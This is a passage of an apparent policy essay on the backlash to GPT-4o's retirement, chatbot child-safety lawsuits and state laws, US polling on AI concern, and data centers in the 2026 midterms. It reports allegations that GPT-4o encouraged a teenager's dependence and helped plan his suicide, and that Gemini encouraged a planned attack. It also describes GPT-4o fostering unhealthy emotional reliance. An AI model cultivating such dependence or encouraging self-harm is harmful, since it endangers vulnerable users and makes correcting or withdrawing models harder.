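GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 7, 2025. On that day OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, with no period when they could use both. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes thousands of people posting petitions, testimonials and complaints within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

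Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also said the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

But the product people got back was slightly different. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when a sensitive or emotional topic came up, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The company also said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

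On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models offered warmer styles and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who had access to it.

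The protest started again, and when Altman appeared on a live podcast in February, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, but it let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some users tried to build their own versions at home with the programming interface that OpenAI still offered.

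### What the protesters asked for

Three researchers analyzed the protesters' posts and found different amounts of attachment. Lai studied English #keep4o posts on X from the first nine days. Wu collected #keep4o posts in 38 languages over eight months. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, took a small sample of Japanese and English posts, mostly from X, from the first 48 hours.

| Study | Posts behind the percentages | Attachment | Work or practical use | Rights, choice or the company's conduct |
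|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 posts from 381 accounts | 27% | 13% | About 16% |
| Wu | 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Naito, Japanese | 74 posts | 78% | 4% | 1% |
| Naito, English | 76 posts | 38% | 7% | 8% |

The categories do not match exactly. Naito put each post in a single category, for example, while Lai found that 6.3% of posts expressed both attachment and dependence on GPT-4o for work. Wu's percentages leave out the many posts that gave no reason. Of all 57,419 posts that Wu could interpret, 15% cited trust, emotional support or a relationship.

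Attachment was the most common motive in all three studies, but much of the protest had other causes. One person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Others complained that they had paid for a choice of models and lost it.

These percentages are shares of posts, so a few very active people can skew them. The accounts Lai studied averaged about four posts each in nine days, and the 6,270 accounts Wu studied averaged about ten each in eight months. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has so far reported only preliminary checks on 200 of them, which covered the reasons people gave but not their demands.

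Wu's figures on demands are still the best available guide to what attached users want from a company. Nearly half of the posts Wu could interpret made a demand. Among those:

- 46% wanted OpenAI to disclose or explain changes, respond to users, or take responsibility for its decisions.
- 42% wanted it to restore or keep GPT-4o.
- 21% opposed changes to how the model behaved, including the switching of emotional conversations to other models and other safety measures.
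- 20% wanted more control over which model they used.
- 4% wanted a permanent way to keep the model, such as a public release of its weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of.

Meeting some of these demands would make AI easier to govern, but meeting others would make it harder. Many people who want stricter AI laws also want companies to disclose changes to their models. But a company that stops redirecting conversations about suicide gives up a safeguard, and nobody can reliably withdraw a model once a company has published its weights.

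Lai also looked at when personal grief turned into a claim about rights. Rights language appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of other posts. It appeared in 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. Expressions of grief and attachment were not clearly more common in either group. Lai interprets this as reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom.

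If Lai is right, withdrawing a model should be less contentious when people get notice and a choice. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026 and offered friendlier settings in its newer models, but Wu found that people posted more around the retirement than at any other time in the period studied. Two weeks may have been too short, or the notice may have given people time to organize.

### The empathy that users missed

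Many protesters thought the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager who wants an AI friend. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o and with two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities:

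| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. The largest gap was in a conversation with a minor who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

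The test doesn't show that users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman instructed all three models to be warm and supportive, which may have hidden a difference in how warm they are by default. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model in its family, and many of the protesters were paying for larger ones. A five-minute script also can't reproduce a year of shared jokes. However, the result suggests that people can campaign for a product without knowing that it is worse at protecting them, since a user who never has a crisis doesn't find out how the model handles one.

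### The cost of changing a model people love

Naito argues that attachment makes later safety changes "politically or commercially costly", because people who see a chatbot as a companion may experience a safety update as losing that companion. If so, companies and regulators have a limited time to act before attachment spreads and changes become harder. Naito compares GPT-4o with Replika, whose users grieved when the company restricted romantic role-play in 2023, and with image generators, whose safety filters mostly drew complaints about performance. The 150 posts he analyzed show that people were attached to GPT-4o, but he didn't ask anyone whether they would accept regulation.

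The GPT-4o case gives partial support to this argument. Protest delayed the retirement by 190 days but did not prevent it. By February 2026, the users who remained could not cost OpenAI much. If 100,000 people each paid $20 a month and all of them left, the company would lose:

100,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 million a year

That is a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. With ten million such users, the loss would be $2.4 billion a year, and the decision would be much harder. So attachment could become a serious obstacle if it spreads, or if a smaller company depends on a few devoted customers.

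A delay of 190 days could also do harm if a model were dangerous to people other than its users. OpenAI did not present GPT-4o as dangerous in that way, and a company that had discovered such a danger might ignore the protests. But if the evidence were ambiguous, as it often is with new technology, a large group of angry customers could give executives a reason to wait.

Some users petitioned governments. Jessica R.'s petition *Stop SB 243 & EU AI Act* (2026) asks California, the European Parliament and the US Congress to amend or abolish SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It requests an exemption for adults who consent once, narrower definitions of manipulation, and an end to most lawsuits by adults under SB 243. It had 629 signatures by May 2026.

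The petition attributes GPT-4o's retirement to the two laws. OpenAI mentioned neither in its announcement, though it may have had reasons it didn't give. California's SB 243 requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they're not talking to a human, but only when the company knows the user is a minor. The petition incorrectly says the law requires these reminders for every user.

This campaign is the clearest example so far of attachment turning into pressure against safeguards, but it was very small. Even if every signer was one of the estimated 100,000 daily users, fewer than one in 150 of those users signed. The protesters directed most of their effort at OpenAI, which could bring GPT-4o back within days, as it had in August, while legislators could not have done so by February.

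### From two lawsuits to state laws

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025, the month OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him to depend on it and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

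Lawyers in such cases treat a chatbot much like a defective product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists four common claims: the design was unreasonably dangerous, the company failed to warn people, it released the product without adequate safety checks, and it misled the public about the risks. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

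The parents also spoke to legislators. Garcia campaigned for SB 243 in California, and in September 2025 she and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the lawsuits exposed flaws in the products and sped up state legislation.

The timing supports only part of that account. New York passed its law on AI companions in spring 2025, before the Raines sued and before the Senate hearing. California's Senate had also approved SB 243 by then, by 28 votes to 4. Garcia's lawsuit may have influenced both states. The Raine case came too late to have started either bill, but it could have helped SB 243 through its last stages, since the governor signed it in October.

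Both laws require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. New York requires this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, for users of any age. California's law adds protections for minors, including measures against sexual content, and will require companies to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. New York's attorney general enforces its law, while Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

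Neither law does much to stop companies from maximizing engagement. An earlier version of SB 243 would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating user engagement, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. Legislators removed that ban before the bill became law. Xin and colleagues conclude that existing law and bargaining with the industry limited what the two states could do about emotional addiction.

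Companies also changed their products, in some cases before any new law applied to them. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that OpenAI introduced new safety features for teenagers soon after the Raines sued. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) says that Meta and Character.AI banned minors from their chatbots, and that Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits in January 2026. Google was involved because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Settlements resolve families' cases sooner, but they leave no court ruling on whether the product was defective.

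State attorneys general also wrote to technology companies in the summer of 2025 about protecting children, and again in December about chatbots that encourage delusions. A lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the second letter showed more than 40 states were looking at the problem. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI.

By November 2026, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). That is up from nearly 100 in August. Most state bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of legislators' interest than of protection. Some of the bills address engagement. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, covers chatbots that optimize for engagement and chatbots that imitate human emotion.

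### Congress and the states

Federal legislation has moved more slowly. In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than it needed under the fast-track procedure. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots and controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use. It would also let states keep or pass stricter laws.

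Several senators from both parties think the bill is too weak and want a "duty of care", which would make platforms responsible for preventing harms such as depression and eating disorders. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee advanced four of its own proposals on addictive design and chatbots in August. Any of these bills that doesn't become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

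Senators have also introduced bills aimed specifically at chatbots, each with a sponsor from both parties:

- The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make companies offer "family accounts" through which parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).
- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, responds to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
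- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic conversations with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

Courts may block some of these rules for restricting free speech, as they have blocked many state laws on children's online safety. Civil liberties groups also warn that rules for minors push companies to check everyone's age, which could mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too.

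### What companies want from the new laws

Companies can help write chatbot laws as well as oppose them. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law Oregon's legislature had just passed, but differed in ways that favored companies. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, an exemption that could cover chatbots from Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive allowed only the attorney general to enforce the rules. Several applied their rules for children only when a company had strong grounds to know a user was a minor.

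Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The bills' similar wording suggests that someone coordinated them, but Transformer did not establish who wrote them, and Google did not respond to its questions. An industry group that includes Google said it had not seen a model bill, and objected that the rules on minors could force companies to collect more data about users.

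A limit on lawsuits would matter a great deal to families like the Garcias and the Raines, who got further by suing than they could have by waiting for an attorney general to act. It would also matter to Google, which had just settled such lawsuits. Sam Hiner, who runs an advocacy group for young people, feared that legislators would feel "they fixed the problem" while children still lacked protection.

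OpenAI worked with Common Sense Media on a California ballot initiative that would have required protections for users under 18, such as a ban on advertising aimed at children. Critics told Bloomberg Government they saw it as a way to avoid stricter rules. More than 70 other organizations have endorsed a tougher model bill. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* sums up that bill by comparing a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire.

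Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for some real restrictions, including a ban on game-like rewards for minors and rules for responding to questions about self-harm. Game-like rewards are a way to maximize engagement, so Google has endorsed a measure that critics of engagement-maximizing technology want. But a rule that applies only to minors would have little effect on Google's business if most of its users are adults.

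### Two unequal campaigns

| | GPT-4o's users | Bereaved parents and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 6,270 accounts used the hashtag; 629 people signed the petition against the two laws | A small number of families, backed by much larger organizations |
| Intensity | About ten posts per account in eight months | Lawsuits, public testimony and long campaigns for particular bills |
| Allies | Mostly other users | Over 70 groups behind one model bill, many attorneys general, and legislators from both parties |
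| Results | About six more months of GPT-4o, and warmer styles in later models | Settlements, limits on minors' access, state laws, and a bill through the House |

The bereaved parents have won far more from governments than GPT-4o's users have. Few legislators want to vote against a grieving parent, and protecting children appeals to both parties. The parents also asked for specific rules that legislators had the power to pass, whereas the users mostly wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available.

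The two groups could still accept the same compromise. The petition against SB 243 supports "strict safeguards" for minors and asks only that adults be free to choose. A law that protected children and left adults alone would satisfy many parents and most attached users, and companies would keep most of their customers. But it would leave most emotional users of chatbots without protection. Pew found similar rates of emotional use among adults and teenagers, and there are far more adults, so adult users outnumber teenage users by about ten to one.

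The parents' success also complicates the claim that a country needs an active public to respond to AI. A few families, with lawyers and sympathetic organizations, helped change several laws within about two years. A 5% drop in meeting attendance would hardly have stopped them. It mattered more that people could see who had been harmed, and that someone with a strong reason to act had the right to sue.

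### Practice for greater dangers, or a substitute for preparing

Child-safety laws could help a government deal with more dangerous AI later. Attorneys general who investigate chatbots will learn how companies test their models and what records they keep. Courts that decide whether a chatbot is a defective product will create rules that other victims of AI can use. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a lawsuit that already connects danger to users with danger to strangers. A father claims that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life. A company found liable in such a case would have reason to guard against both dangers.

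However, lawsuits work best after someone has suffered a harm that a jury can trace to a company. They can't compensate anyone for an irreversible catastrophe, and the threat of one may not deter a company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Most of the chatbot rules don't transfer easily to catastrophic risks either. A company could remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and follow every procedure on suicide, without testing whether its model would help someone attack a power grid. Regular reporting to a state agency is more useful practice, because regulators of more dangerous systems would also need companies to tell them about problems.

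The laws could also draw attention away from larger risks. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* notes that Google wants a special regulator for the most advanced systems and thinks existing law can mostly handle more familiar harms. That division would leave chatbots with the weaker regulator, but it also shows that a company can support rules on both kinds of danger. California and New York, the first states to regulate companion chatbots, have also passed laws on developers of the most advanced AI. So regulating chatbots did not use up those legislatures' willingness to regulate AI, though both may be unusually willing to regulate technology.

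A political trade is a more immediate risk. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification. Depending on its wording, such a deal could give parents some of what they wanted while removing state protections against other dangers. The popularity of child safety would then directly reduce the country's capacity to deal with more dangerous AI.

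At least some child-safety advocates have rejected trades of this kind. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that passing a weak federal law and then overriding the states would be "a nonstarter". Ambrose instead sees a danger that a patchwork of state rules will make compliance harder without protecting children. A single strong federal law could satisfy both, but Weiss thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one.

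Limits on engagement might do more to reduce catastrophic risk than the other chatbot rules, though nobody designed them for that purpose. If companies could not train or design chatbots to deepen attachment, fewer people would fight to keep a model that a company or government had good reason to shut down. Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release, so that officials know when withdrawing it is becoming difficult. He also recommends announcing retirement dates well in advance and temporarily letting people use the old and new models side by side. Such rules would have to cover adults, who made up most of the likely market for GPT-4o and can vote against a politician who takes their companion away.

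## Public concern and votes as AI use has grown

The people who campaigned over GPT-4o or over a child's death had unusually strong reasons to act, but the critics' claim is about the public as a whole. If engaging products make people complacent, then as more people use chatbots, the public should become less worried about AI or less likely to base their votes on it.

Americans have become more concerned about AI as its use has grown, which contradicts the simplest version of this prediction. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2026 the figure was 52%, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally.

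The timing is less helpful to the critics' opponents than those two figures suggest. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group. The table adds a simple average of the four groups, and the share of adults who told Pew they had used ChatGPT, as reported by Gottfried and colleagues:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Average of the four groups | Used ChatGPT |
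|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37.3% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 37.8% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52.5% | 18% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 50.3% | 23% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50.8% | 34% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 53.0% | 44% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and fewer than one in five adults had tried it. Its use has more than doubled since then, while average national concern has hardly changed.

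The differences between age groups are harder for the critics to explain. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A lulling effect should produce the opposite pattern, because 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. Concern has grown fastest among young adults even though one in five of them seeks emotional support from a chatbot.

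But young adults differ from their parents in other ways. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) links their growing concern to fear that AI will take jobs, and people at the start of a career have the most to lose. Chatbots could be slightly reducing young people's concern about AI while worry about jobs increases it by much more.

### Would people have worried more without chatbots?

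Many people both use AI and worry about it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Elon University survey, which found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. Only 49% told Pew in February that they use chatbots at all, so the two surveys probably counted different things. Most users in the Elon survey were generally positive about their own use, but 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers and 22% had felt manipulated. Among all adults, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people.

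These totals do not show whether heavy users worry less than light users. They could, even while national concern rises, because the national figure depends on both groups:

national concern = h × H + (1 − h) × L

National concern, the share of all people who are worried, is hH + (1 − h)L, where h is the share of people who use AI heavily, H is the share of heavy users who are worried, and L is the share of everyone else who are worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people are heavy users at first, and that 25% of them are worried, compared with 40% of everyone else. National concern is then 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 40, or 37%. A few years later, half the population uses AI heavily, and bad news about jobs has raised worry by 20 percentage points in both groups. National concern is now 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 60, or 52.5%.

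In this example, concern has risen sharply, but heavy users remain 15 points less worried than everyone else. If heavy use causes that difference, its spread has held concern down. If only 20% of people had remained heavy users, the later figure would have been 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 60, or 57%. Rising concern therefore can't disprove the critics' claim, because the products may have kept concern 4.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

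Heavy use may not cause the difference, though. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, and if that explains the difference, the spread of AI need not have reduced anyone's concern. A deactivation experiment could separate these explanations if the researchers later asked both groups how much AI worries them.

The flat average since 2023 is compatible with the critics' argument, because one might have expected concern to grow as AI became far more capable. Chatbots may have held it down. It could also be that the people most inclined to worry were already worried by 2023, or that the rest got used to the news. Concern may also have started rising again after Pew's June survey, since YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported an increase in September.

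A 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos found more enthusiasm about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. But this doesn't show that AI products made people in the more enthusiastic countries less worried. People in a fast-growing economy may expect new technology to make them richer, and people who trust their government may expect it to handle the dangers. Enthusiasm may also have come before heavy use. A single survey can't rule out these explanations in the way the television studies could.

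### Fear of extinction and the most important issue

Pew's question about "daily life" could cover anything from customer service chatbots to military robots, but other polls have asked directly about the gravest dangers. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters called this almost certain.

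That 17% is hard to interpret. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked voters for the most important problem facing the country, and only 3% picked AI. If both polls are right, at least four in five of the people who believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity think another problem is more important.

Some of them probably don't seriously believe it, and gave a dramatic answer because their answer had no consequences for them. Others may believe it but think voting won't help. In February, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. The critics would add Postman's argument that entertainment has taught people to hear alarming news and do nothing about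 it. All three explanations predict high concern and low salience, so we can't tell from these polls which ones are right.

### How AI drove 1% of votes, or 56%

AI was a prominent issue in congressional elections for the first time on November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both houses. Polls seem to disagree widely about how much AI mattered. Many asked about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

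| Poll | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers are the most important issue in deciding my vote (in their own words) | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI is the most important problem facing the US | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers are the most important issue in my vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove my vote | 1% |
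| AP Voter Poll, election | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC exit poll, election day | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |

The first two figures appear in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the Cygnal figure appears in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The other three come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

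The polls disagree mostly because they measured different things. The low figures come from polls that measured voters' main issue, and the high ones from polls that measured how much AI or data centers mattered. If every voter cared most about grocery prices and second most about a nearby data center, data centers would score 0% in the first kind of poll and perhaps 100% in the second. Even 56% was low for the NBC poll, in which 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

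Question wording also made a large difference. TrueDot randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. People tend to say an issue had some influence unless a pollster first lets them say it had none. OpenAI paid for the survey, but the random split makes the gap between the two halves convincing.

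It seems that about a third of voters gave data centers some weight and a few percent put them or AI first. That is a low priority for something so many people call a threat to human survival, but a higher one than in 2024, when AI was hardly an election issue. In the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime and gun policy.

A few percent of voters can also matter in a close race. If 3% of voters decide mainly on AI, and they split 80 to 20 between two candidates who would otherwise tie, the winner's margin is 0.03 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1.8 percentage points. If the share is Cygnal's 1%, the margin is 0.6 points. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, describes politics as stitching together small groups of intense voters.

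An issue can also matter to voters without helping either candidate. Reason magazine notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, so voters saw little difference between the candidates on the issue.

Exit polls are also a limited test of the critics' claim because they include only people who voted. If chatbots or feeds had made some citizens too contented to vote, the polls would miss them, and the remaining voters might look more engaged than the country as a whole.

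### Data centers on the ballot

Local referendums are better evidence than polls that people will act, since someone has to organize them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on data centers that day. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, passing 27 measures against data centers, including outright bans, and defeating 13 that favored them. Lundry counts 47 measures, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

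In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. Petitioning against a council decision is the kind of political participation that critics expect engagement-maximizing technology to erode. The Wilmington case shows that people still participate this way, but it doesn't show whether they would do so more often without that technology.

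These places were not a random sample, because measures reached the ballot mostly where data centers were already controversial, and 21 of the measures were in Ohio alone. But the opposition extends well beyond those towns. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data center in their community, including 62% of Republicans. NBC also found 76% opposed.

Opposition to data centers was higher when the question was about places nearer to voters. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers in the country as a whole, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. The ballot measures followed a similar pattern. The side that wanted limits averaged 81% when voters were asked whether they wanted data centers in their area, and 79% on particular projects. It averaged only 51% on five measures that set up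 procedures without mentioning data centers. The only measure it lost was one of these five, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about a quarter of the 430 people who voted wanted to require an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

That result is discouraging for people who want the public to press for AI safety. A law that makes companies test their models before release creates a procedure, which people don't see in their daily lives. The 86% who told Quinnipiac they want independent safety standards might shrink to a much smaller majority in a real referendum, after opponents had campaigned against the details.

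### The campaign groups

AI companies and their critics spent heavily through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending, with $44.4 million by groups that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million by groups that wanted lighter ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

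Leading the Future, the largest industry network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million, much of it from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). All three candidates it backed in competitive general election races lost. It spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

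Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, had mixed results. The Democrats it supported in the general election won, but most of its Republicans lost. It also lost the most expensive contest of the year, a Democratic primary in New York. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on advanced AI, while Leading the Future, the industry network, spent over $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

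Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they considered too close to AI companies. All ten of their targets lost. Nine were Republicans, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted. Gage warns that it is hard to tell what the money achieved, because Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that year.

The same problem affects Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost (87%) had records of promoting AI. That figure means little without knowing what share of all House Republicans had such records. If that share was also close to 87%, promoting AI made no difference. Win rates can mislead too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main network backed the winner in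 about 92% of its races mostly because it chose safe ones. In competitive races, its candidates won 10 of 18.

Much of the funding for the organized campaign for AI safeguards came from inside the industry, which makes the campaign harder to interpret as public pressure. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and employees of AI companies gave to several of the pro-safety groups. This suggests that regulation can have organized support even when the public is distracted, but that support partly depends on a company the safeguards would regulate.

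### What voters were against

Voters objected to data centers mainly because of their local effects. When the TrueDot survey asked what worried people about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the power grid, and 13% water use, while 15% named harms from AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists noise and land use. Lundry says "You can't vote down grocery prices," and thinks people voted against data centers because they were the one visible part of the rising cost of living.

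Some of the opposition was about AI itself. In focus groups held by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, people described data centers as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the same *Newsweek* discussion that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just beginning. Mamo said people were mad because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

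Loss of control over advanced AI is a different complaint, and it was much less prominent in the campaign. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but Democrats' advertising on AI concentrated on tax breaks and electricity bills. Children's safety also got some attention, for example when Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Even in Quinnipiac's poll, Americans worried more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humanity.

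The public noticed AI and acted, but mostly not on the gravest danger, loss of control. That gives the critics some support, but distraction is a poor explanation. People too absorbed in their phones to notice loss of control would probably have missed a zoning dispute as well. Voters acted where the harm was close, affected them personally and could be stopped by a vote. Loss of control has none of those features yet, and it would lack them even if nobody used a chatbot.

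Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided few votes outside local contests, but that the election made strong federal AI legislation much more likely. Voters angry about their electricity bills may have elected legislators who will also regulate advanced AI, even though the voters didn't ask for that.

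## How far AI policy depends on public attention

The voters who turned against data centers in November 2026 will make AI safer only if politicians convert public demands into suitable laws. The main political science studies of how often politicians do what the public wants don't cover AI, but they suggest when public attention matters most. Several recent laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, can be used to check whether this holds for AI.

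### The public as a thermostat

Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. People don't need to know the details of a policy. They only need to notice whether there is too much or too little of it:

signal = preferred policy − actual policy

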